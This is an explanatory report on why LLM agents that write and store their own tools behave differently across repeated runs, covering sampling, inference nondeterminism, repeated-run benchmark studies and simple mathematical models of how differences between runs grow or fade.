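# Run-to-run variance in LLM agents that build their own tools

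## How an agent builds a tool library

Some software agents built on large language models write small programs for themselves, save them, and reuse them on later tasks. Because the model generates text partly by chance, two copies of the same agent with the same starting point and tasks can build different collections of programs and behave differently afterwards, which is called run-to-run variance.

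### Models, agents and tools

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces them one at a time. From the text so far it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it and starts again. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through a toy case with a vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car", which become probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The conversion follows the softmax formula:

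p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the developer sets. At T = 1 the model draws "cat" about two times in three. The probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86 at T = 0.5 and drops to about 0.50 at T = 2. Most developers allow some randomness because it keeps the text from repeating itself, while a low temperature keeps out the unlikely tokens that spoil quality (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). At temperature zero the model always takes the top-scoring token, but in practice runs can still differ.

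Each drawn token becomes part of the input for the next draw, so an early difference carries forward. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) calculates that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of twenty tokens.

An agent is a system that acts, observes what its action did and adjusts. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe an agent built on a language model as the model plus a harness, which is ordinary code around the model. The harness assembles the prompt, reads the model's output, carries out whatever action the output specifies and puts the result into the next prompt. The model's output can vary by chance, and this variation starts to matter when the harness turns the output into an action. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent that receives the same message twice. In one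 run it asks a clarifying question, and in another it checks the account first, so the two runs continue with different information.

A model can only output text, so an agent takes every action through a tool, which is a piece of code with a name and a description that the agent can call. People write most tools, but the agents discussed here also write their own and store them in a tool library for reuse on later tasks. The main reason to keep these tools is to avoid repeating work. In *Phronix*, Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) asked an agent without a tool library to add performance tracing to a genomics workflow. It finished after 50 calls, including 39 shell commands, but saved none of them as a script, so a second run would have had to work out all the steps again.

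### The loop, followed through one tool

Suppose an agent has to find the year a museum opened, and its tool library is empty. The answer is on the museum's website, so the agent could use a tool that fetches a web page and returns its text. Systems differ in the details, but the order of steps is much the same. The agent searches the library, writes the missing tool, runs it, repairs it, stores it, and deals with duplicates.

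The harness can search the library by a fixed rule, though in some systems a model reads the list of tools and chooses one. *Beyond Static Tools* (Lu, Kong et al., 2026) describes Test-Time Tool Evolution, a system for scientific problems that uses such a rule. Its model breaks a problem into operations and describes each one. The harness turns these descriptions, and those of the stored tools, into vectors and compares them by cosine similarity. If the best match reaches a set threshold, the agent reuses that tool, and otherwise it writes a new one.

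Two runs can already diverge at this point if the model answers the museum question from its training data in one and requests a page reader in the other. Even if both runs have a page reader in their libraries, the model may describe what a later task needs as "retrieve the page" in one run and "look up the opening year" in the other, and it's possible that only one of these descriptions meets the threshold.

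The model must then decide how general the tool should be. It could specify `fetch_page_text`, which takes any address, or `get_museum_opening_year`, which is of little use for anything else. Developers encourage the general version. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Yunjue Agent Tech Report*, start the Yunjue Agent with no tools and prompt it to prefer a `get_weather` tool that takes the city as an input to a `get_weather_beijing` tool. Such instructions narrow the choice, but a model could still specify a tool that reads web pages, one that also accepts PDF files or one that also returns tables. All three are general, but they lead to different requests for new tools later.

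Then the model writes the code. It can choose among several standard Python packages for extracting text from a web page, and their output differs slightly. One version of the tool might keep the navigation menus, while another might cut off long pages. These differences don't appear in the tool's name and may barely appear in its description, which is often all the model sees when it picks a tool for a later task.

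Running the tool exposes some faults, which the agent then tries to repair. The pattern goes back to *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Voyager ran each new program in the game and returned the error messages and the game's feedback to the model, which then revised the code. A program entered the library only after a separate model call judged the task complete. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moved on to another task. Each repair is sampled from the model, so repairs can differ between runs. If the museum's site blocks automated requests, one run may fix the reader by imitating an ordinary browser, and another may run out of attempts. The second run then has no reader in its library, which is a larger difference than having a slightly worse one.

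Methods differ in how strictly they check a new tool before storing it. Lu and colleagues test the tool's syntax, run it and check that it makes sense for the scientific domain, then split it into smaller functions that later tasks can reuse separately. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025), which deals with agents that operate websites, describes running the new functions and checking whether they solve the task. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) finds such checks across the methods it reviews, but cautions that passing tests may show only that a function avoids immediate failure. For example, two quite different page readers can both pass on the museum's page and may not disagree until many tasks later, on another site.

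Finally, the system has to deal with duplicate tools. This matters most when an agent works on several tasks in parallel, since each task may produce its own page reader. Three recent systems each use a different rule for handling duplicates.

| System | When two tools count as duplicates | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Phronix (Devarajan and colleagues) | Their code has the same fingerprint once comments, documentation and the function's name are gone | The harness refuses the new tool |
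| Test-Time Tool Evolution (Lu and colleagues) | Their similarity score reaches the threshold | The harness drops the new tool |
| Yunjue Agent (Li and colleagues) | A model judges that they perform the same action | A model writes one tool to replace the group |

If an agent writes two page readers that do the same job with different packages, the Phronix rule would keep both because their code differs. The rule of Lu and colleagues would keep only the first if the two descriptions were close enough. The Yunjue Agent would probably merge them, as it did with several web scrapers in one published example. Merging is meant to remove variation, but it can also add some because the model generates the merged code anew.

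Many systems also prune their libraries. Lu and colleagues cap the library at 500 tools in their tests and drop rarely used ones when it overflows. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a method that, for each problem, tries using the current library, writing new functions, and doing without either. Every 500 problems, it deletes tools used fewer than log₂₀(n) times, where n is the number of problems so far. The threshold is about 2.1 uses at the first pruning. A page-reading tool written at problem 10 has had much more time to reach that threshold than the same tool written at problem 490, which is one reason the final library depends on the order of the problems.

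Runs can diverge at any model call in this loop, and developers usually sample with some randomness. Lu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 for their main results, and Li and colleagues used 0.7.

### Tools, skills and memories

Agents also keep written instructions and notes. Devarajan and colleagues use "skill" for a document that the harness loads into the prompt when its description matches the task. The document explains how to do that class of task, which tools to use in what order and what to check. A memory entry records a preference or a past decision and carries over between sessions. Some agents also store workflows, which are written sequences of steps. "Learned artifact" is the umbrella term for anything an agent writes and keeps for later use.

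Whether an agent stores a procedure as code or prose affects variance, because code does the same thing each time the agent calls it, while a model has to interpret a written instruction afresh at every reading. Devarajan and colleagues therefore put whatever has one right answer into code and leave only matters of judgement in prose. In their genomics example, installing the tracer became a tool because the missing compiler setting was the same every time on that machine, while deciding which functions were worth tracing stayed a skill. Code is also easier to check before use. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) ranks formats by how well they can be verified in advance, and it places programs, which allow static analysis, well above free text.

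Reusing a tool does not guarantee correct or identical results. A tool with a bug repeats the same error when given the same input, and a tool that reads a web page returns different text when the page changes. Chance also still affects how the agent writes a tool and whether it decides to use one.

Papers use the word "skill" for different things. In Voyager, a skill is an executable function, which this report calls a tool. Elsewhere, a skill can be a page of advice or a folder that mixes advice with scripts. A finding about one kind of artifact may not hold for another, and there is less evidence on executable tools than on written skills and memories.

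### From Voyager to the systems of 2026

Voyager, in 2023, was an early and influential demonstration that an agent could build up a library of its own code. Its results also varied between runs, with only one of three crafting a diamond tool, although Wang and colleagues had set the temperature to 0 for every model call except the one that proposed tasks, where it was 0.1. Minecraft generates its terrain procedurally, so the model may not be the only source of the difference. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) trace later work in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*. CREATOR, also from 2023, separated designing a general tool from applying it to a particular problem, and CRAFT built specialised toolsets for different domains. By 2025, Alita and Live-SWE-agent were creating tools as soon as they met a gap in their abilities, while SkillWeaver turned successful sessions on websites into reusable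 functions. The systems of 2026 start with few or no tools and build larger collections. Lu and colleagues grew a library of 925 tools from an empty one, and Phronix, from October, pairs each tool with written guidance on when and how to use it.

The size of a library depends heavily on the tasks. In *Memento-Skills*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) started an agent with five basic skills, including web search and terminal commands. Each skill is a folder of written instructions, prompts and helper scripts, so the evidence is not about tools alone. The agent picks a skill and attempts the question, and a judge that has the correct answer grades the attempt. After a failure, a model identifies the skill most responsible and rewrites it. If that skill's success rate has fallen too low, the agent restructures it or creates a new one. The system runs a generated test on each change and undoes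 changes that fail.

The agent finished with 41 skills on GAIA, a set of practical questions for AI assistants, and 235 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions. Zhou and colleagues connect the larger number with the breadth of HLE's eight subject areas. But the agent also trained on 788 questions for HLE and only 100 for GAIA. It added 0.29 new skills per question on HLE and 0.36 on GAIA, so the number of questions may account for most of the gap. The agent built only one library for each benchmark, so we can't tell whether a second run on the same 100 GAIA questions would end near 41 again.

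### Learning twice from the same tasks

A learning run is one pass through a stream of tasks during which the agent builds or changes its artifacts. An execution run is one pass through a set of tasks with the artifacts held fixed. Two execution runs with the same library can still differ because the model samples its outputs. Two learning runs can differ for the same reason, and also because they leave the agent with different libraries.

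A common score is pass@1, the share of tasks that the agent solves in a single attempt. Retries inflate a score quickly. On its GAIA training questions, Memento-Skills had a pass@1 of 65.1%, and retries raised its score to 91.6% by the third round.

Saturation is the point within one learning run at which the agent is adding few new tools. Agreement is the degree to which separate learning runs end with equivalent libraries or behaviour. Saturation in a single run does not establish agreement, because another run might stop adding tools with a different library. For example, one run might level off with a single general page reader, while another might level off just as early with four narrow readers that happen to cover every site in its tasks.

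When the same system learns twice from the same tasks, the results can match in three ways. The code could match line by line, which is a strict test. A looser test is functional equivalence, where two tools do the same job on the same inputs, whatever their names or code. The agents could also have equal pass@1 even though their libraries differ, but they may still solve different tasks. If each agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, they may have as few as 20 solved tasks in common.

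## Randomness in an agent whose tools do not change

An agent that learns nothing still gives different results when it repeats a task. Anyone comparing two learning runs needs to know how much they would have differed without learning. A Salesforce study of learning agents, for example, includes baselines with no memory. Most repeated-run studies cover only these simpler agents, which use tools written by people and keep nothing between tasks.

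An agent whose tools do not change still produces results that vary between runs, for four reasons. The model samples its text at random, the computer rounds its arithmetic differently between runs, outside services change, and a grader that is also a model may give the same answer different scores.

### Sampling

A chance difference in one sampled token affects everything after it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how quickly repeated runs diverge as a result. They ran coding agents repeatedly on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which are real GitHub issues with automated tests for the solutions, and compared the runs token by token. With DeepSWE-preview, a model tuned for coding, half of the pairs of runs had diverged by about the fifth token at a temperature of 1.0.

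At temperature zero, the median split came at token 56, still within about the first 1% of the runs' length. For example, sampling can't explain why two runs of the model Qwen3-32B had different results when adding a feature to Django, a Python framework for websites. Their first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with a plan to search for a particular class and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

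### Rounding and the inference batch

Computers store most numbers with a limited count of digits and round off the rest, so the order of an addition can change its result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI company, illustrates this with three numbers:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that the 0.1 lies beyond its last stored digit. Rounding removes the 0.1, so the subtraction gives 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Longer sums have more steps where rounding can change the total. When Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

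A language model adds up thousands of products to compute each score, so a change in the order of addition can change the score. Thinking Machines ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU) and got the same answer to the last bit every time. It explains that the other operations needed to run a model are normally just as repeatable. It argues that a common explanation for varying output, that GPUs split a sum among many cores which finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models.

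The order changes because the inference batch changes. The batch is the group of requests that a model server computes together. With many requests in the batch, each core can work through whole sums. With few requests, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split one sum across several cores and add up the partial results. This groups the numbers differently, which changes the rounding. One person's output therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the server.

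Thinking Machines shows the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows should not affect the result for that row, but the two results differed by as much as 1,669. This difference is small relative to the largest individual products in these sums, which run up to a million.

Most rounding differences have no visible effect because the same token still has the highest score. But if the top two tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can swap them, and the rest of the text continues from a different token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 paper, reports that the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can all change a model's responses. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer,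 so an early difference can affect more of the text that follows.

The inference batch is different from the evolution batch, which is the set of tasks that a tool-building agent handles in parallel before it merges the new tools into its library. The agent's developer chooses the size of the evolution batch, and that size affects which tools are available when the agent starts a task. The size of the inference batch depends on traffic at the server and affects only the rounding. An agent that handles more tasks in parallel may also send the server more requests at once, but any effect on rounding is separate from the effect on which tools are available.

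### What deterministic inference fixes

Thinking Machines' remedy makes the order of addition independent of the batch size. It rewrites the three operations in a model that involve long sums: matrix multiplication, attention (which combines information from earlier tokens) and a rescaling step called RMSNorm. The fixed order uses the chip less efficiently when there are few requests.

The company then tested the deterministic version with 1,000 identical requests. According to a post on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the standard software produced 80 different completions and the deterministic version produced one. The same post reports that a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 seconds with the deterministic version, about 60% longer. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post from a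 company that sells code-editing models, puts the overhead at about 34%. Neither figure applies generally, because the overhead depends on the model, the hardware and how busy the server is.

With this software, the same prompt gives the same text at temperature zero. At higher temperatures, the server must also reuse the same random seed. The guarantee covers one combination of hardware and software, and Thinking Machines warns that another GPU or software version may give different numbers. Users can get this guarantee only if they control the server or their provider offers it.

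Some set-ups produce identical runs without special software. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran a Llama model on their own eight GPUs and found that repeated runs at temperature zero were identical. Bjarnason and colleagues hosted two of their three models themselves, but those runs differed. They may have differed because inference batches change constantly on a server that works on many coding tasks at once, or because the coding agents ran real commands whose timing could vary.

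Setting the temperature to zero can reduce an agent's success rate. In a simple harness called nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the coding tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at zero. Another model, Devstral-2, was unaffected. Deterministic software with a fixed seed could avoid this loss because it makes output repeatable even at temperatures above zero.

### Changing services and graders

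A deterministic server repeats its output only if the prompt is the same, and an agent's prompt contains the results of its tools. Those results can differ because a web page has changed, a search engine has reordered its list or a service has responded too slowly. Improving the server's arithmetic can't remove these differences. Researchers can replace live services with recordings or simulations, but then they no longer measure how the agent varies in ordinary use.

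Few studies measure this source by itself. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) list unstable services, rate limits and timeouts among the causes of variation, and they count a timeout after 120 seconds as a wrong answer. Their results do not separate these causes from sampling. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery in simulated worlds, also changes two things at once, because every repeat uses new noise in each world.

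Grading noise is easier to isolate, since a researcher can grade the same recording several times. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images and tools, a model graded the same recordings three times. The standard deviation of the success rate was 0.95 percentage points for a GPT-5.4 agent and 0.79 for a Kimi 2.6 agent. When agents built on the same two models repeated the tasks from the beginning, the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70. The grader may therefore account for much of the apparent spread between runs. Three repeats give only a rough estimate, though, and the GPT-5.4 agent had different settings in the two tests.

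### Three measures and one example

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks four times each. It solves task A in all four runs, task B in three, task C in one and task D in none. Its pass@1 is 8 successes out of 16 attempts, or 50%.

Two related measures describe what happens over several attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a researcher has recorded m attempts at a task, of which c succeeded, the estimates for that task are:

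pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the four runs form C(4, 2) = 6 pairs. For task B, all six pairs contain at least one success, and three contain two successes.

| Task | Runs solved | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 3 of 4 | 100% | 50% |
| C | 1 of 4 | 50% | 0% |
| D | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% |
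| Average | 50% | 62.5% | 37.5% |

The two averages differ by 25 points, which is the chance that two runs have different results on a randomly chosen task. That makes the gap a convenient measure for comparing studies.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, compares two kinds of variation. Some tasks are harder than others, and an agent may also do better or worse on the same task from one attempt to the next. Mustahsan and colleagues define it as:

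ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

In the example, the success rates of the four tasks are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and their variance is 0.208. The variance among repeated attempts is 0 for tasks A and D and 0.25 for tasks B and C, for an average of 0.125. The ICC is 0.208 / (0.208 + 0.125), or about 0.63. A value of 1 would mean that each task had the same result on every attempt. Mustahsan and colleagues call values of at least 0.75 good, values from 0.50 to 0.75 moderate and lower values poor. The same arithmetic can separate differences between tool libraries from differences between executions with one library.

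### A steady total can hide unsteady tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest of the repeated-run studies. They tested 12 configurations (three models, two harnesses and two temperatures) ten times each on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts. Within each configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points overall and from 1.0 to 1.8 at temperature zero. The paper's abstract reports standard deviations "exceeding 1.5" at temperature zero, but only some of the temperature-zero configurations were that variable. Temperature zero did not reduce the spread in any case.

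A standard deviation of one or two points can occur even when the results on individual tasks are highly random, because chance successes and failures mostly cancel in a total over 500 tasks. An agent that solved every task with a probability of one half would have a standard deviation of only √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points, if the tasks varied independently.

Results on individual tasks varied much more. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness had a pass@1 of 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 only 15.5%, so about 37% of tasks were solved in some of the five attempts but not others. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a much higher pass@1 of 63.5%, and 27% of its tasks had mixed results.

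When developers compare two agents by running each once, a lead of two or three points could easily be luck. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, it takes about nine runs per agent to reliably detect a true difference of two points, and 36 to detect a difference of one point.

Some agents vary less. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, repeated its tasks five times with ten models on local servers, using the same settings and a deterministic scorer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean score over 28 tasks had an average standard deviation of 0.013. Partial credit helps explain this stability, because a changed detail can turn a pass into a failure without moving the mean score much.

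### Variation on questions for AI assistants

Mustahsan and colleagues studied GAIA and a second benchmark, FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. They asked two models with web search all 165 GAIA validation questions, 64 times each. The table shows their accuracy and ICC figures. The last column, calculated from their published variances, is the chance that two attempts at the same question have different results.

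| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Two attempts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |

The last column suggests that GPT-5 was less consistent than GPT-4o on Level 3, although Mustahsan and colleagues interpret its higher ICC as a large gain in consistency. GPT-4o failed almost every Level 3 question almost every time, so its results seldom changed. Its ICC was low because the questions barely differed in how often it solved them. GPT-5 solved some questions reliably and others only sometimes, which increased both between-task and within-task variance. An ICC is therefore hard to interpret without the within-task variance.

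The ICC also tends to be too high when there are few repeats. For GPT-4o on Level 1, it falls from 0.648 with two attempts per question to 0.561 with 64. A question's success rate over two attempts is noisy, and the formula counts some of that noise as a difference between questions. The 64-attempt figures imply that this effect alone would produce an ICC of about 0.64 with two attempts, close to the 0.648 the study found.

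On a sample of 50 FRAMES questions, the ICC ranged from 0.496 to 0.735 across eight set-ups. GPT-5 with search had the highest accuracy, 77%, and the lowest ICC. Compared with GPT-4o with search, its results varied more from one attempt to the next, and the questions also differed less in difficulty for it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on GAIA and on 26 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, with five runs per task. They set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it. They measured outcome consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task with five successes or none scores 1, a task with four scores 0.36, and a task with three scores 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier preprint calculated this measure incorrectly,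 so its figures cannot safely be compared with these.

The project's results page, *Consistency on GAIA*, listed 12 agents in June 2026, with outcome consistency between 0.52 and 0.72. By the published formula, two runs of the least consistent agent would differ on about 30% of the tasks, and two runs of the most consistent on about 18%. Consistency had little to do with ability: the most consistent agent solved 20.0% of the tasks, so much of its consistency came from failing the same tasks each time, while an agent that solved 71.5% had a consistency of 0.70.

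Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily across 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more in which one they use.

A better agent may also look less steady if it succeeds about half the time, because chance can affect outcomes most at that rate. In *Unsatz*, a DeepSeek agent had the same outcome in all three repeats on 66 of 80 simulated worlds, and a Gemini agent on 68. GPT and Claude, the leading agents, ran on a smaller selection of worlds, where they solved about half of their attempts and their variance between repeats was more than twice as high.

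### Repeating an agent and changing it

Chance can also outweigh deliberate changes to an agent. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating a galaxy's redshift, which is related to its distance, from images. Each task already had a specialist model, which the agent had to find and write code to run. The researchers varied the information in the prompt, the agent's use of reasoning, its instructions to check its work, its time limit and the size of its language model. They ran each of the resulting 432 configurations five times on every task.

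In pooled results from the three tasks on which the specialist was better than the agent's own model, repeating the same configuration accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores among runs that made a genuine attempt. Differences between configurations accounted for the other 46%. Including the failed attempts raised the share from repetition to about 61%.

These shares depend on which configurations the researchers chose to compare, and those ranged from no information about the specialist model to a complete recipe for using it. If the configurations had been more alike, chance would probably have accounted for a larger share. The figures also leave out runs that didn't finish in time, as many as 38% of runs on one task.

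Outcome consistency differed widely between tasks. It was 0.99 on a DNA classification task, where almost every completed run made a genuine attempt, and 0.73 on the galaxy task, where more than half of the completed runs failed to clear a low minimum score. Configurations with higher scores also varied less from run to run. Information affected the score more than any other factor, including the choice of model, so a clear recipe may make an agent both better and more consistent.

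### Where runs separate

A token-by-token comparison finds the first difference in wording, which may be harmless. Other studies look at the agent's actions. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 short office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, for a total of 1,140 recordings. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so the only source of variation was the model, which ran at a temperature of 1.0.

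To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted how many changes would turn one list of tool names into the other and divided by the length of the longer list. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score, which averaged 0.87. The arguments, the inputs the agent gives to a tool, matched less well, with two calls at the same step sharing 69% of their argument values on average. This average understates how well arguments match when the tools are the same, because a step scores zero if the two runs call different tools. Final messages were identical less than 5% of the time.

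Runs were also correct more often when the model called the same tools in nearly the same order each time. The more consistent half of the model and task combinations were correct in 90.2% of runs, against 61.2% for the other half. Differences in arguments did not predict failure, and many were trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. However, the link between tool order and success is partly a result of the scoring, which counts a run as wrong if it leaves out a required tool. Difficult tasks might also cause both more varied behaviour and more failures.

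Tool order may be less stable on longer tasks. Rabanser and colleagues use essentially the same similarity score for sequences of actions, and the 12 agents on their results page scored only 0.49 to 0.73 on GAIA. Those agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders. GAIA questions can require many steps on the open web, while even Yagubyan's hard tasks averaged three tool calls. The share of matching arguments fell from 72% for clearly specified tasks to 52% for vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow".

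How an agent's tools are arranged can affect how reliably it solves a task, even when the tools can do roughly the same things. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) compared coding agents that had only a command line with agents whose tools offered similar abilities but were arranged differently, in a setup called Atomic. For one model, Qwen3Coder-30B, Atomic raised the chance of solving a task five, seven or nine times in a row by about 6 to 7 percentage points. The gain was about the same with 30 repeats as with 10.

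Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied a system in everyday use that answers questions about a company's products by searching the documentation. The system decides what to search for and how many searches to make. They asked it 739 questions ten times each. For each question, they knew one page that contained the answer, and they checked whether the system retrieved it.

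The average run found the right page for 61.5% of the questions. At least one of the ten runs found it for 69.4% (the pass@10 of retrieval), and all ten found it for 50.9% (the pass^10). For the other 18.5 points, about 137 questions, some runs found the page and others did not. These figures do not measure correct answers, because a different page may also contain the answer and a system can misread the right one.

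Gupta and colleagues then compared every pair of runs on the same question. In about a quarter of the pairs, a model acting as judge found that the answers were not equivalent. They traced each of these 8,092 pairs back to the first step at which the runs acted differently:

- In 43.9% of the pairs, the runs first differed in their searches. The number of searches launched together in the first round was the most common single cause, at 20.1% of all the pairs.
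- Different reasoning came first in 17.0% of the pairs, and in 12.2% one run went through more steps.
- In 18.0% the runs had followed the same search process and differed only in the final text. These included 185 pairs whose answers contradicted each other on a fact.

The percentages depend on the similarity thresholds that Gupta and colleagues chose. Still, early decisions stand out here as they do in Yagubyan's study, where 60% of the first differences in tool use came in the first two steps. A rule could fix the number of first-round searches, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested whether that would help. A simpler system that searched only once found the right page in 61.8% of its runs, so the freedom to plan searches did not improve retrieval, although it led to more complete answers.

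### Runs that agree on a wrong answer

Repeated runs can agree because they all make the same mistake. Mehta and Datta ran their Llama agent ten times at a temperature of 0.5 on each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different documents. The agent was right in all ten runs on 64 questions and wrong in all ten on 23. On 21 of the 94 questions they analysed in detail, most runs gave the same answer but at most 20% of runs were correct.

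The paper also compared the model's internal state at the fourth step across runs. When the states were more similar, later behaviour tended to be steadier, but the states were about as similar for questions the agent consistently got wrong as for those it got right. Some of the apparent mistakes may come from the scoring. In another of the paper's experiments, which used a more lenient rule for matching answers, the standard agent was right about 92% of the time. A strict scoring rule can consistently mark correct answers as wrong, and repeating the runs will not reveal the error.

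The fourth task in the study by Wiedmann and colleagues, a set of 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy, is a clearer case. Answering alone, the agents' own model scored 96.7%, while the specialist model available to the agents scored 67.1%. The agents still used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%. They used it even when the prompt did not mention it, and a tool that let some agents check their score before submitting brought little improvement.

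## Why chance differences grow or fade once tools are kept

An agent that keeps nothing between tasks starts each one from scratch, so a lucky or unlucky choice on one task can't affect the next. If the agent keeps a library of tools, a choice made while writing a tool can affect every later task that uses it. For example, if one run writes a page reader that drops tables and another writes one that preserves them, the two runs may still differ because of this fifty tasks later.

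Two simple mathematical models, a recursion and an urn, show when a chance difference between runs grows or fades. Both are illustrations, and nobody seems to have fitted either to an agent that writes its own tools. The experimental findings come from real agents, but mostly ones that keep written skills or reflections.

### The library as a recursion

Let L(t) be the library after t tasks. The next library depends on the present one, the next task and chance:

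L(t+1) = F(L(t), x(t+1), e(t+1))

F stands for the loop of searching, writing, testing and merging, x is the task, and e covers every chance event, such as sampling or a change to a website. Two learning runs with the same tasks in the same order share every x but have different e. Because L(t) goes into the next update, a chance event at task 3 can affect what the agent does at every later task.

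The order of the tasks also matters, since an agent may write a new tool for a task that comes early but reuse an old one if the same task comes late. *PATH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn over long periods, addresses this kind of dependence and says earlier benchmarks generally can't measure it.

Suppose that a single number d describes the gap between two runs, such as the difference in the share of web pages that their tools can read. Each task multiplies the existing gap by a and adds a fresh chance difference u, which averages zero and has variance s²:

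d(t+1) = a·d(t) + u(t+1)

Multiplying a quantity by a multiplies its variance by a², and the variances of independent quantities add up. The variance V of the gap therefore follows

V(t+1) = a²·V(t) + s²

If a is below 1, the variance settles at the value V that the update leaves unchanged, so V = a²V + s². Solving this gives V = s²/(1 − a²), which is about 5.3 s² at a = 0.9. At a = 1 none of the gap fades, so every task adds another s² to the variance.

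| a | Effect of one task on an existing gap | Variance after 100 tasks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Removes it | s² | s |
| 0.9 | Shrinks it by 10% | 5.3 s² | 2.3 s |
| 1 | Leaves it as it is | 100 s² | 10 s |
| 1.05 | Enlarges it by 5% | about 169,000 s² | about 410 s |

The last row can't describe a real agent, because two shares of web pages can't differ by more than 100 percentage points. With this kind of growth, the gap between two runs would widen until it reached that limit.

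At a = 0.9, half of a given gap between runs fades after about seven tasks. The runs still don't become identical, because new differences arrive as fast as old ones fade. A real library also has many properties, and each may have its own a. A difference caused by a bug that crashes a tool should fade quickly. A difference in which package the tools use to read web pages may persist, and a difference in a habit that later tools copy from earlier ones may grow.

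### Two rival tools in an urn

Suppose a library contains two page readers, A and B, that work equally well, and the agent has used each once. For each new task, it picks a reader with probability proportional to past use. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour.

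Two tasks are enough to show the effect. The agent picks A for the first task with probability 1/2. A then has two of the three recorded uses, so the agent picks it again with probability 2/3, and the chance of A both times is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of B both times is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one use of each. Every split is equally likely for any number of tasks, so after 100 tasks A is as likely to have done 3 of them as 50 or 97. In about 22% of runs, one reader has done at least 90 of the 100. If the agent had tossed a fair coin for every task, this would practically never happen.

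Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that A's share of the uses settles down in every run, but is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Two runs under identical rules end up 33 percentage points apart on average. Yet each run looks stable by itself, since after 100 tasks one more use moves the share by less than a percentage point. A developer who watched only one run would see the share level off and could easily assume that other runs would settle at the same value.

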